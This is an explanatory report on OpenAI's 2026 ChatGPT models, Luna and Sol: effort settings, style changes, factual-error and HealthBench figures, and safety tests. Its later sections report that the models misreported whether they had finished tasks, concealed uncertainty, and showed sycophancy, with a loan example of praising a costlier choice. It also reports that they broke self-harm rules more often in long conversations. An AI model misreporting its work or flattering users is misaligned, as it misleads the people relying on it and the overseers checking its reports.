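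- On the $100 plan, GPT-6 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro share one weekly allowance, so changing from one to the other gains no extra messages.

An automatic switch from GPT-6 Pro to Medium is a large drop in effort, so someone using the top level to check a contract should look at which model and level produced the later answers. Running out of GPT-6 Pro usage doesn't affect the subscription or mean that OpenAI has restricted the account for misuse.

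### One loan question at four settings

The loan comparison shows how the choices differ in practice. In this table, the token counts, the speed of 100 tokens a second and the answers are all illustrative:

| Setting | Reasoning tokens | Wait before the answer | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | 0 | Almost none | Says B is cheaper because of its lower rate, or does the sum in the reply and finds that A is cheaper |
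| Luna with Think | 1,500 | 15 seconds | Works out both totals, includes the fee and finds that A is cheaper by $68 |
| Sol at Instant | 0 | Almost none | Probably includes the fee, but has little chance to check the sum |
| Sol at High | 4,000 | 40 seconds | Gives both totals and also considers what happens if the borrower repays early |

If the borrower paid off the loan after a year, Offer A would be about $225 cheaper, because the borrower would have paid the full $400 fee on B but missed nearly half of the interest savings. A free user could learn this from Luna by asking about early repayment. More effort makes the model more likely to mention it unprompted, but does not guarantee it.

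Sun and colleagues tried each task at the lowest effort level and repeated it at the highest only if the first answer failed a check. Across all the models and tests, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest level, and it cut the median cost by about 25% on AIME and 41% on GPQA. The borrower could do the same by asking without Think, comparing the totals with the lenders' paperwork, and tapping Think if they don't match. The method depends on having a reliable way to check the answer, which people asking for advice often lack.

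### What happened to the automatic router?

A year earlier, OpenAI had tried to make this decision for users. When it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it added a router to ChatGPT that chose a model for each request. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router based its choice on the type of request, its complexity, the tools it needed, and any explicit wish such as "think hard". The router also learned from users' behaviour.

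GPT-5 launched as a set of stronger and weaker models with a router that chose between them, though many people had expected a single model. Fortune (2025) reported that many critics blamed the router for the disappointing launch. Within days, OpenAI let users choose between Auto, Fast and Thinking. Sam Altman still expected that "most users will want Auto", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

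OpenAI then let subscribers set how long the Thinking model should reason, according to BGR's *GPT-5's Thinking Speed Update Lets You Decide How Long ChatGPT Should Reason*. Plus subscribers could choose Standard or Extended, and Pro subscribers could also choose Light or Heavy. Windows Report's *You can now choose how hard GPT-5 can "think" in ChatGPT* gave the internal values as 5 for Light, 18 for Standard, 64 for Extended and 200 for Heavy. The 2026 slider appears to have developed from this control, since OpenAI's November help page still describes Medium, now one of the two thinking levels on Plus, as "standard thinking" and High, the other, as "extended thinking".

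The router got more people to use reasoning. Altman said that the share of free users who used a reasoning model rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. OpenAI still removed the router from Free and Go when GPT-5.2 Instant was the everyday model, but kept it for Plus and Pro. According to The Decoder, OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience, and that it might bring the router back once the technology improved.

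Some automatic switching seems to have returned to Go by mid-2026, because OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 exempted automatic switches from the limit of ten Thinking messages. In August, Business Today reported that subscribers could still let ChatGPT detect when a prompt needed more thought. By November, OpenAI had removed the setting for this, called "Higher intelligence", from Plus and Pro on the web, but Business customers kept it.

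Choosing the right effort level in advance is hard for both people and software. When Sun and colleagues let models pick their own level from a task description, the results were not consistently better than with random choices. OpenAI's router learned from real use and may have done better. But a user who sets the level at least knows which one they chose, and can try again at a higher one.

Manual control disadvantages people who never use it. Before the router, fewer than one free user in a hundred used a reasoning model. In its August system card, OpenAI likewise describes the lowest reasoning settings as covering "the vast majority of usage". More free users may try Think because it is easier to find than the old model menu and has a much larger allowance, but most free answers probably still come from Luna at its quickest setting.

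## What changed in GPT-5.6 Sol for Plus and Pro subscribers?

Plus and Pro subscribers got a retuned version of GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 August 2026. In July, their quick answers came from GPT-5.5 Instant, and Sol was used only at medium effort or higher. The retuned Sol replaced Instant for quick answers too, so people who mostly asked quick questions moved to a new model, while those who already used Sol for harder questions got a revised version of it.

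### A version for Chat only

OpenAI calls the new version of GPT-5.6 Sol the August release and the original the July release. The August release runs only in Chat. Work and Codex still use the July release, so the same app has two different models called GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI said it made the split because it had optimised the August release for everyday chats. Axios quoted its list of such tasks, which included "quick questions, web research, advice, planning, writing, and decisions". OpenAI did not explain further, but the two kinds of use call for different behaviour. Someone asking about the weather usually wants a few sentences, whereas an agent that edits dozens of files has to be thorough, and training it to leave out details could make it less so.

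A subscriber who starts a plan in Chat and moves it to Work switches models and may notice a difference in style.

In November, OpenAI again made a separate Chat version, this time of GPT-6.2 Sol. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported that it improved image understanding, instruction following and web research.

### What OpenAI said it had changed

Responses from the August release should begin with a direct answer, fit the amount of detail to the question and use less formatting, such as headings and bullet points. A quick question should get only the context it needs. A request for a plan or for research should get a fuller response, with the main recommendation still easy to find. Headings and bullet points help in a packing list but break up a two-sentence reply.

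OpenAI also wants Sol to correct users when agreeing with them would not help. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Suppose the borrower from the loan comparison writes, "I'll take B, since the rate is lower." A sycophantic model might praise the choice and explain how to apply. A more useful model would point out that the $400 fee makes B $68 more expensive.

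This is the hardest of the changes to check. OpenAI gives no example in the announcement, and its system card has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI has also published no figures on the opposite error, correcting people who are right.

Finally, OpenAI says Sol makes better use of the pages it finds, especially when an answer depends on a date, a number or a rule. For example, if a search returns both last year's and this year's tax deadlines, the model has to select the one that applies. OpenAI reports far fewer factual errors than with GPT-5.5 Instant, but does not say how much of the improvement comes from better use of sources.

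Some of OpenAI's August promises, including less formatting, repeated earlier ones. When GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May, OpenAI described its answers as "tighter and more to-the-point", with fewer emojis and follow-up questions, according to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Is Smarter, More Accurate, and Less Obsessed With Emojis After Upgrade* (2026). Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5.5 Instant is now the default* found the answers shorter in a test of seven prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade* reported that OpenAI soon updated the model to make its replies more natural and cut down on long bulleted lists.

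### Why use one model for quick and slow answers?

Before August, users who wanted a deeper answer instead of a quick one had to switch models, from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.5 Thinking in the spring and to Sol in July. A model picks up its habits of phrasing and layout in training, so two models can sound different even when they give the same advice. The style could therefore change mid-conversation when a user asked for more thought on a single question.

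With the August release, more effort can change Sol's conclusion or add to its answer, but the tone should stay much the same because the same training shaped answers at every effort level. OpenAI has not published a test of this.

Subscribers could still see a different style in some places, because the slider's Pro level used Sol Pro and ChatGPT could switch to another model when a thinking allowance ran out.

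The change also removed one of the choices subscribers had faced in July, when Axios called the new model names, reasoning levels and subscription tiers a "jumble". But subscribers still had to choose an effort level. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* questioned whether this choice would help, since users had largely ignored the earlier model switcher. In its view, picking the right model had probably mattered much more than picking among five reasoning levels.

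### The bicycle ride to Ocean Beach

OpenAI illustrated the new style with a question from a cyclist in San Francisco, who wants to ride from the Mission district to Ocean Beach after work "without getting soaked". OpenAI printed the replies from both models in full. The first replies compare as follows:

| | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Probably yes" | "Yes" |
| Wind | Headwind with gusts of 20–25 mph | Headwind of 10–20 mph, perhaps with stronger gusts |
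| Temperature | Upper 60s °F, falling to the low 60s | No figures in the text |
| Fog and sea spray | Could leave the rider damp | Not mentioned |
| Beach hazards | Official warning of high surf and rip currents | Not mentioned |
| Clothing | Light windbreaker | Light wind layer |
| Extras | None | A weather widget and an offer to send an alert if rain appears |
| Length | About 175 words | About 70 words |

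The cyclist then adds that they will leave around 5:30. GPT-5.5 Instant goes through rain, temperature, wind and fog again, then gives a separate prediction for each half of the route, in about 165 words. Sol answers in about 50 words, putting the chance of rain at 0% and repeating the advice to bring a windbreaker.

OpenAI prefers Sol's reply because it answers the real question first, identifies wind as the main issue and keeps only what the rider needs. The first two reasons are weaker than they sound because GPT-5.5 Instant also opened with the answer and said the rider was more likely to be slowed by wind than to get wet. The replies differ more clearly in how much each model added after that. Sol's second reply suits the question much better, since a departure time doesn't call for going through the whole forecast again.

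Some of the cuts are debatable. Few people would miss the temperatures, which the widget may show anyway. But the cyclist asked about getting wet, and with no rain in the forecast, fog and spray were the most likely causes. Although the surf warning didn't concern the ride itself, a short warning about rip currents would have been worth the space, because someone cycling to a beach might go into the water. Sol instead used 20 words to offer to watch the forecast for rain, which it had just described as very unlikely.

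OpenAI chose the example itself. It shows what the company was aiming for, and a typical pair of answers may differ much less.

### Are Sol's answers shorter on average?

OpenAI's August system card does give average lengths for one subject, health. HealthBench is a set of tests in which a model answers health questions and earns points for meeting a list of criteria. The Professional version covers questions from clinicians. These are the mean lengths of the answers, in characters:

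| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Change from GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,724 | 1,922 | 1,514 | −21% |
| HealthBench Hard | 1,693 | 1,794 | 1,450 | −19% |
| HealthBench Consensus | 1,717 | 1,919 | 1,511 | −21% |
| HealthBench Professional | 2,285 | 2,775 | 2,894 | +4% |

On the main test, the average answer shrank from about 325 words to 255, a drop of about 22%. The drop was much larger in the bicycle example, where Sol used about 65% fewer words across the two replies.

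The results also support OpenAI's claim that Sol adjusts its level of detail to the question. Its answers to clinicians were 1.9 times as long as its answers on the main test, compared with 1.4 times for GPT-5.5 Instant.

Sol scored higher than GPT-5.5 Instant on all four tests even before OpenAI adjusted the scores for length, although shorter answers can score worse because they leave out something on the list of criteria. About two thirds of Sol's 3.6-point improvement on the main test came from the adjustment, which gives extra points to answers under 2,000 characters.

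The older models' figures are a reason to be careful with promises of brevity. OpenAI presented GPT-5.5 Instant as more concise, but its answers were 6% to 21% longer than GPT-5.3 Instant's on these tests. The reviewer for Tom's Guide found the opposite with seven prompts, so the result may depend on the subject. Health questions alone don't show how long Sol's answers are when someone asks for a recipe or help with an email.

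A comparison between the July and August releases would be more useful to subscribers who already used Sol in July. OpenAI did not include the July release in the HealthBench table, and the example in its announcement also uses an Instant model for comparison.

### How did users and reviewers respond?

Most of the early coverage repeated OpenAI's description. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT with a smarter GPT-5.6 Sol and unlimited free chats* listed the style changes but commented only on the free plan. The Decoder tried the models and found the difference in quality between the free and paid tiers "hard to miss". This is favourable to Sol, but The Decoder gave no details of its tests and assessed quality in general rather than brevity or tone.

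There are few independent tests of the new style, probably in part because the August release is not available through OpenAI's developer service, which researchers usually use to send large numbers of prompts. They would have to type their questions into Chat by hand and judge a small sample of answers.

The clearest user reaction came when OpenAI decided to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Sol had become the default for paying subscribers in October 2026, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed in the model menu. In November, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-5.6 on 23 December and make GPT-6.2 Sol the default, according to Qué!'s *OpenAI jubila GPT-5.6 y pone a GPT-6.2 Sol por defecto* (2026). Users protested on X about losing a favourite. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, called GPT-5.6 a popular chat model and reported that its fans considered GPT-6.2 inferior.

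The protests show that GPT-5.6 had a loyal following, but not how large it was, since people who disliked the model had little reason to post. They also don't show whether people liked the model because of the August changes. Some may have just got used to it.

OpenAI's users have objected to a replacement before. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in 2025, a Reddit user quoted in TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5's downgrades* called the new model "creatively and emotionally flat". TechRadar attributed the complaint to GPT-5 not mirroring the user's tone as GPT-4o had. In November, the users who spoke up wanted to keep Sol, though its shorter answers and readiness to correct people could have drawn the same complaint from anyone who wanted a warmer companion.

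Subscribers who relied on OpenAI's help page could easily have missed the retirement date. OpenAI still listed GPT-5.6 Sol there as a separate menu option and told subscribers that the GPT-6 rollout would not retire older models.

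## How much more accurate are the new models?

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol both made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, the model they replaced in Chat. On financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 62% less common with Luna and 68% less common with Sol, according to OpenAI's August announcement. Luna's improvement on other kinds of questions was about half as large. These percentages are relative to GPT-5.5 Instant, so they don't measure how often Luna is wrong.

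### How OpenAI counted the errors

OpenAI describes the test in its August system card. It used three sets of prompts, which it selected because models are especially likely to make false statements, or "hallucinate", in reply to them:

| Prompt set | What it contains | Fall in errors, Luna | Fall in errors, Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality-heavy | ChatGPT conversations that depend heavily on facts | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
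| User-flagged failures | Conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error | Roughly 30% | Roughly 60% |
| High-stakes | Difficult medical, legal and financial questions | Over 60% | Roughly 60% |

The figures in the announcement come from the high-stakes questions, on which Luna did best. The 30% figure is probably a better guide for questions about history or a software setting.

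OpenAI does not explain why Luna improved so much more on high-stakes questions. It may have focused Luna's training on those subjects. Luna's answers may also have become more cautious, and an answer that refers someone to the rule in their own state makes fewer claims that could be false.

A separate AI model with web access looked for factual errors in the answers. OpenAI then calculated the share of claims that were wrong and the share of answers with at least one error. Two models can match on the first measure and differ widely on the second. Suppose each writes ten answers containing ten claims each, and gets five claims wrong, or 5%. If the first model makes all five errors in one answer, 10% of its answers contain an error. If the second makes one error in each of five answers, 50% of its answers do.

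For example, OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking model got 0.8% of its claims wrong but made at least one major error in 5.8% of its answers, according to AIgazine's report on the model's system card.

The 62% and 68% in the announcement are reductions in the number of answers containing errors. For the three prompt sets, OpenAI's written summary mentions only "factual error rates", which could mean either answers with errors or individual errors. This may be why Sol's improvement is 68% in the announcement but roughly 60% for the prompt sets. TNW shortened the announcement to "62% fewer factual errors", which omits the restriction to high-stakes questions and wrongly describes the figure as a drop in individual errors. An answer that goes from three errors to one has improved, but it still counts as an answer with an error.

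OpenAI calls Sol's improvements statistically significant, meaning that chance is unlikely to explain them, but does not use the phrase for Luna's. A fall of over 60% is unlikely to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size, though the 30% figures are less certain.

### What a 62% fall means in practice

A relative fall doesn't give the number of wrong answers that remain. OpenAI states no absolute rates in its announcement or in the text of the system card, so the first column of this table is illustrative:

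| Answers with an error, GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna, 62% fewer | Sol, 68% fewer | Faulty answers avoided with Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | 19 in 100 | 16 in 100 | 31 |
| 20 in 100 | 7.6 in 100 | 6.4 in 100 | 12.4 |
| 5 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 | 1.6 in 100 | 3.1 |

Based on the figures in the top row, a person relying on Luna for legal questions would still get a faulty answer about one time in five. Based on those in the bottom row, the rate would be about one in 50, and many people would never notice the improvement.

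Errors also add up over a long conversation, which matters more now that free users can ask as many questions as they like. At the error rates in the middle row, someone who asked ten questions about a tax dispute, each with the same chance of an error, would have an 89% chance of getting at least one faulty answer from GPT-5.5 Instant, compared with 55% from Luna and 48% from Sol. That is a real improvement, but the person would still have to check anything they planned to act on.

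Even the true rates from this test would be a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI says it chose difficult prompts and warns that the results do not show how often users see errors in ChatGPT. Most everyday requests, such as rewording an email, give the model fewer chances to get a fact wrong.

### What could distort the comparison

Shorter answers account for some of the fall. An answer with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error, even if the model is no more reliable on each claim. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, cutting an answer from ten claims to eight lowers its chance of containing an error from 18.3% to 14.9%, a fall of about 18%. Luna's and Sol's answers were both about a fifth shorter than GPT-5.5 Instant's on OpenAI's main health test. If they were also a fifth shorter here, brevity would explain a modest part of a 62% fall and more than half of a 30%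 fall. Making fewer claims does not in itself lower the error rate per claim, so that rate is the better test of reliability.

As OpenAI describes it, the grader checks for false statements but not omissions. A model could score well even if it left out the deadline for an appeal, an omission that might hurt the user more than a small mistake would.

The grading model can make mistakes too. If it misses the same share of errors from every model, the relative fall stays the same. But if it wrongly flags correct answers at the same rate for every model, OpenAI's figures would understate the improvement. Suppose the true share of faulty answers falls from 20% to 8%, a drop of 60%. If the grader also flags 5% of each model's correct answers, the measured share would fall from 24% to 12.6%, a drop of only about 48%.

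The user-flagged set is also limited because it consists of questions that earlier models got wrong. It may miss weak points specific to Luna, which users could report only after its release.

For many Plus and Pro subscribers, the use of GPT-5.5 Instant as the baseline matters more than any of this. Someone who already used a reasoning model for legal or medical questions was not starting from Instant's error rate. In July, OpenAI compared Sol with the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 on conversations users had flagged. Sol made only "slightly fewer" factual errors, though it was much less likely to repeat the specific mistake the user had reported. The comparison used the July release, but it suggests that much of the 68% comes from giving a stronger model to people who ask quick questions. Subscribers who already used Sol at medium effort probably gained much less in August.

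OpenAI also replayed past ChatGPT conversations with the July release of Sol to predict how it would behave in ordinary use. Compared with GPT-5.5, Sol concealed its uncertainty about 10% less often and misreported whether it had finished a task about 30% less often. OpenAI played down an apparent increase in made-up facts, saying these were very rare and its automatic judge was less precise at detecting them.

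### How do the models score on health questions?

The grader doesn't detect omissions, but HealthBench partly makes up for this by giving points for including what the person needs to know. The test has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the criteria for judging the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's guide to the test, *HealthBench*, gives an example in which an answer about insulin treatment can earn 5 points for explaining why the patient needs it.

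Besides the main test and the Professional version for clinicians, OpenAI reports HealthBench Hard, which contains especially difficult conversations, and HealthBench Consensus, which uses only criteria on which several physicians agreed. In the table, the first number is OpenAI's score after an adjustment for length, and the number in brackets is the plain score:

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | Luna, August | Sol, August |
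|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 51.4 (50.9) | 53.3 (50.7) | 55.0 (52.1) |
| HealthBench Hard | 22.9 (21.3) | 28.7 (24.9) | 31.4 (27.1) |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.7 (94.6) | 94.8 (94.6) | 95.5 (95.3) |
| HealthBench Professional | 38.4 (40.7) | 44.1 (46.8) | 54.0 (56.6) |

OpenAI wrote that Sol and Luna both improved on every test, but for Luna this is true only of the adjusted scores. On the unadjusted scores, Luna is 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Instant on the main test and level with it on Consensus.

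### Does the length adjustment flatter Luna?

On the main test, OpenAI leaves the score of a 2,000-character answer unchanged. It takes away 2.99 points for every 500 characters above that length and adds points at the same rate for every 500 below it:

adjusted score = plain score + 2.99 × (2,000 − length) ÷ 500

GPT-5.5 Instant's answers averaged 1,922 characters, 78 below the 2,000-character mark, so the adjustment raises its score by 0.5 points, from 50.9 to 51.4. Luna's averaged 1,567 characters, 433 below the mark, so its score rises by 2.6 points, from 50.7 to 53.3. This moves Luna from 0.2 points behind GPT-5.5 Instant to 1.9 points ahead.

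OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. An answer that lists 20 possible causes of a headache will probably include the one the physicians were looking for, but the patient may not be able to pick it out. A developer could also raise a model's score just by making its answers longer. OpenAI estimated the effect of length by running several of its models at different levels of wordiness and measuring how their scores changed.

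The objection is that the adjustment can give back points Luna lost for leaving out a warning sign, when a shorter answer doesn't benefit a patient if that sign is missing. The formula also doesn't account for why an answer is short, so even a blank one would receive a bonus of about 12 points. Because OpenAI used its own models to work out the rate, the correction may not suit a model with a different style.

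Luna's answers met about as much of the main test's criteria as GPT-5.5 Instant's did, in almost a fifth less text. People who want a quick answer will see that as an improvement, but it is weaker evidence that Luna knows more about health. A difference of 0.2 points in either direction is too small to matter.

The other tests give better evidence of progress. On HealthBench Hard, Luna leads GPT-5.5 Instant by 3.6 points before the adjustment and 5.8 after it. On HealthBench Professional, where Luna's answers were slightly longer, it leads by 6.1 points before the adjustment and 5.7 after it. In July, OpenAI recommended relying on the Professional version to compare the best models, because it thought further differences on the original would soon be mostly noise. It had also found that gains on the Professional version better predicted gains on its other internal health tests.

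Answers written by physicians scored 43.7, according to Wizwand's list of published results, *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. Luna's 44.1 is almost the same, GPT-5.5 Instant's 38.4 is lower, and Sol's 54.0 is well above it. The scores are probably on the same scale, since the list gives GPT-5.4 the same length-adjusted score that OpenAI does. But the benchmark measures only written answers, while a physician treating a patient can also examine them and order tests.

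### Why did the July release score higher?

OpenAI used the same length adjustment in its July and August system cards. These are the adjusted scores:

| Test | Luna, July | Luna, August | Sol, July | Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 55.8 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 32.0 | 28.7 | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.1 | 94.8 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 55.7 | 44.1 | 60.5 | 54.0 |

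Luna scored 11.6 points lower on HealthBench Professional in August than in July, and Sol scored 6.5 points lower. OpenAI may have tested the models with less reasoning in August. It ran that month's safety tests at the lowest reasoning effort and its tests of dangerous capabilities at the highest, but it does not give the setting for HealthBench or the factual-error test. Retuning the models for everyday chat may instead have made them worse at clinical questions, but this is less likely.

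GPT-5.5's scores suggest that Luna's score dropped because it used less reasoning effort. On the same test, the reasoning version of GPT-5.5 scored 51.8 and GPT-5.5 Instant scored 38.4, a gap of 13.4 points, which is close to Luna's drop. If the August figures are for Luna at its quickest setting, they reflect the answers most free users get, and the Think button might recover some of the lost points. A free user with a complicated health question therefore has good reason to try Think.

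The setup of a test can change the result in other ways. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected the HealthBench scores of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, because the company had configured the test wrongly.

### What did outside testers find?

Most independent scores for Luna and Sol are for the July release, which developers can use. They are still useful for comparing the models with others and for seeing how much scores depend on reasoning effort.

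Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, helped OpenAI evaluate the GPT-5.6 family before its release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol comes close second to Claude Fable 5* (2026) put Sol one point behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Sol's result and Luna's score of 51 both come from tests at the maximum effort setting, which free users do not get by default.

The company later tested the July release of Luna at every effort level, on a newer version of the index. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* also includes separate scores for professional fields:

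| Luna's effort level | Intelligence Index | Finance | Law | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 16 | 17 | No score |
| Low | 21 | 23 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 25 | 27 | 28 | 24 |
| High | 32 | 34 | 33 | 30 |
| Extra high | 35 | 37 | 35 | 33 |
| Max | 37 | 40 | 37 | 36 |

Luna's score at maximum effort fell from 51 to 37 because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in the index, not because the model got worse. Within the table, Luna's overall, finance and law scores are all more than twice as high at maximum effort as they are without reasoning. Launch scores at maximum effort are therefore a poor guide to quick answers in Chat. The scores also combine factual questions with long professional tasks, so they don't measure how often Luna would get an ordinary question about a mortgage wrong.

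At maximum effort, Luna almost matched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 38. With reasoning off, Luna was further behind, scoring 16 to Sonnet's 23.

LLMBase's *GPT-5.6 Luna (Non-reasoning)*, which republishes scores from Artificial Analysis, lists a GPQA score of 64.5% for the July release of Luna without reasoning, close to Sun and colleagues' result. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard academic questions, Luna without reasoning got 6.7% right. Few people ask ChatGPT questions that hard, but Luna's quick answers to them are unreliable.

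**Does Sol admit when it doesn't know?** Artificial Analysis also runs AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions in six fields, including health and law. A model gains points for correct answers, loses points for wrong ones and scores zero for declining to answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's measure is very different because it covers everything the model writes.

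GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort got 57% of the original questions right. Its hallucination rate was 86%, meaning that it answered 86% of the remaining questions wrongly instead of declining or giving a partial answer. Out of every 100 questions, it got about 37 wrong and declined or only partly answered six.

Artificial Analysis found that, at maximum effort, the July release of Sol was slightly more accurate than GPT-5.5 but had a higher hallucination rate. Accuracy and hallucination rate can both rise without any increase in wrong answers. If, of 100 questions, Sol got 59 right and 37 wrong and declined four, it would have made as many errors as GPT-5.5 but declined less often, and its hallucination rate would be 90%. Sol's overall result on the test was slightly better than GPT-5.5's.

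This result is consistent with OpenAI's 68%, because the release, effort level and baseline were different. It also fits OpenAI's finding in July that Sol made only slightly fewer errors than the reasoning version of GPT-5.5. Because Sol's hallucination rate is high, users can't treat a confident tone as a sign that its answer is correct. Other developers have made much more progress in reducing hallucinations. By autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a hallucination rate of 4% on a revised version of the test.

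Another test checks whether a model notices that a question makes no sense. The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) gives the July release of Sol a detection rate of 27.3%, 59th of 158 entries. Sol ranked second in the same list on a set of very hard maths problems, solving 83% of them. The digest gives no effort level for either result. A model can therefore excel at well-posed problems and still go along with a question that rests on a false assumption. If the August release is more willing to correct users, as OpenAI intended, it might score better on the nonsense-question test.

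### How large is the gap between Luna and Sol?

The free and paid models look almost equally accurate in the announced figures. For every 100 faulty answers GPT-5.5 Instant gave to high-stakes questions, Luna would give 38 and Sol would give 32, about 16% fewer than Luna.

The gap between Luna and Sol is much larger on the other two prompt sets. For every 100 errors by GPT-5.5 Instant, Luna would make roughly 70 and Sol roughly 40. Sol also scores almost ten points higher than Luna on health questions from clinicians.

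The Decoder argued that smaller models are generally less reliable, and cited a data analysis that the previous Instant model got completely wrong but its larger reasoning counterpart did not. OpenAI replied that Luna was an improvement over GPT-5.5 Instant and that it was wrong to describe free users as "restricted to a weaker experience".

In tests, Luna improves on the old free model, most clearly on high-stakes questions and difficult health questions. But OpenAI found in July that larger models tend to make fewer factual errors, and using Think does not make Luna larger. A free user who needs a reliable fact will usually gain more from opening and checking the source than from asking Luna again.

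## What do the safety tests show about longer free conversations?

In simulated conversations about self-harm, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol broke OpenAI's rules about three times as often as the model they replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. On a test that grades only one reply, the three models scored almost the same. The weakness seems to appear mainly in longer conversations, which free users can now have without limit. OpenAI reported these results in its August system card, but added that its online experiments had shown no increase in harmful responses.

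### How OpenAI tests for harmful replies

Each test is a set of conversations in which a model might write something OpenAI's policies forbid, such as encouragement to self-harm. The score is the share of replies that stay within the policy, so 0.95 means 95 replies in 100 were acceptable. OpenAI has used AI models as the graders since at least October 2025, when its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* described the method.

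Like the factual-error tests, these are deliberately hard. OpenAI built them around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, so a score of 0.93 on self-harm doesn't mean 7% of ChatGPT's everyday replies on the subject break the rules.

OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, so the scores apply only to Luna's quick answers. In July, OpenAI wrote that reasoning helps its models follow policies and resist attempts to get around them, so Luna may behave better with the Think button on. The August card has no safety scores that would confirm this.

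OpenAI also tested the models without ChatGPT's separate safety systems. Those systems can check or block what a model writes, so users might never see some of the failures found in the tests.

These choices make the tests more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often users come to harm. Because the tests are built from older models' mistakes, they should favor new models, so a new model that does worse deserves more attention than one that does better.

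### Simulating a long conversation

A long conversation can go wrong gradually. Someone might first complain about work, mention an hour later that they have stopped seeing friends, and then hint that they see no way out. The model's input includes its own earlier replies as well as the user's messages, so a tone it adopted early can carry over into its response to that hint. OpenAI had admitted by 2025 that its safeguards were less effective in extended conversations, according to *OpenAI data suggests 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly*.

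In OpenAI's standard tests, the conversation is fixed in advance and the grader judges only the model's final reply. In the simulations, an artificial user responds to whatever the model writes and tries to lead it into a bad answer. A poor reply near the start can change everything that follows. The grader judges every reply the model gives, and the score is the share that comply:

| Model | Self-harm | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
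|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.816 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original | 0.839 | 0.965 | 0.996 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | 0.852 | 0.988 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June | 0.967 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| Luna, August | 0.911 | 0.965 | 0.977 |
| Sol, August | 0.901 | 0.961 | 0.981 |

The June version of GPT-5.5 Instant broke the rules on self-harm in 3.3 of every 100 messages, compared with 8.9 for Luna and 9.9 for Sol. Failures on emotional reliance, which means unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT, rose from 1.1 per 100 messages to 3.5 for Luna and 3.9 for Sol.

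OpenAI describes only Sol's drop on self-harm as statistically significant, and calls Sol's other results largely comparable to the June model's. It doesn't say whether the drops for Luna, the model free users get, are significant. Luna's score on self-harm fell by 5.6 points and Sol's by 6.6, so if OpenAI tested both on a similar number of conversations, Luna's drop is probably not due to chance either.

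The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant failed on 14.8 of every 100 self-harm messages, and the June update cut that to 3.3. The August models lost roughly half of this improvement. By this measure, free users now have a safer model than they had in early June, but a less safe one than in July. On emotional reliance, Luna scored lower than both the May and June versions.

On the standard self-harm test, the June model scored 0.937, Sol 0.934 and Luna 0.932, a difference of at most 0.005. If the August models handled self-harm worse in general, this score should also have dropped noticeably. Conversation length is the most obvious explanation for the gap between the two tests, but it may not be the only one, because the tests use different conversations.

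### What the scores leave out

OpenAI measures failures per message and doesn't report how many conversations contained one. If failures were independent, a conversation with ten replies would have a 61% chance of containing at least one failure at Luna's rate, compared with 29% at the June model's rate. Real failures probably cluster, because a conversation that has gone wrong tends to stay wrong. Fewer conversations would then contain a failure, but those that did would have more bad replies.

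The card also doesn't report how long the simulated conversations were, or whether failures became more common towards the end. This is the most important missing information for judging unlimited chat, because longer conversations add little risk per message if Luna's failures come mostly in the first few replies, but a lot if they come mostly after the thirtieth.

The simulations also don't cover what happens when someone fills one chat and opens another, as free users with small context windows often have to. The new chat may contain none of the earlier warning signs. By September, OpenAI had a safeguard called safety context that combines such signals from several conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's largest model with this safeguard. OpenAI did not report a result for Luna with it.

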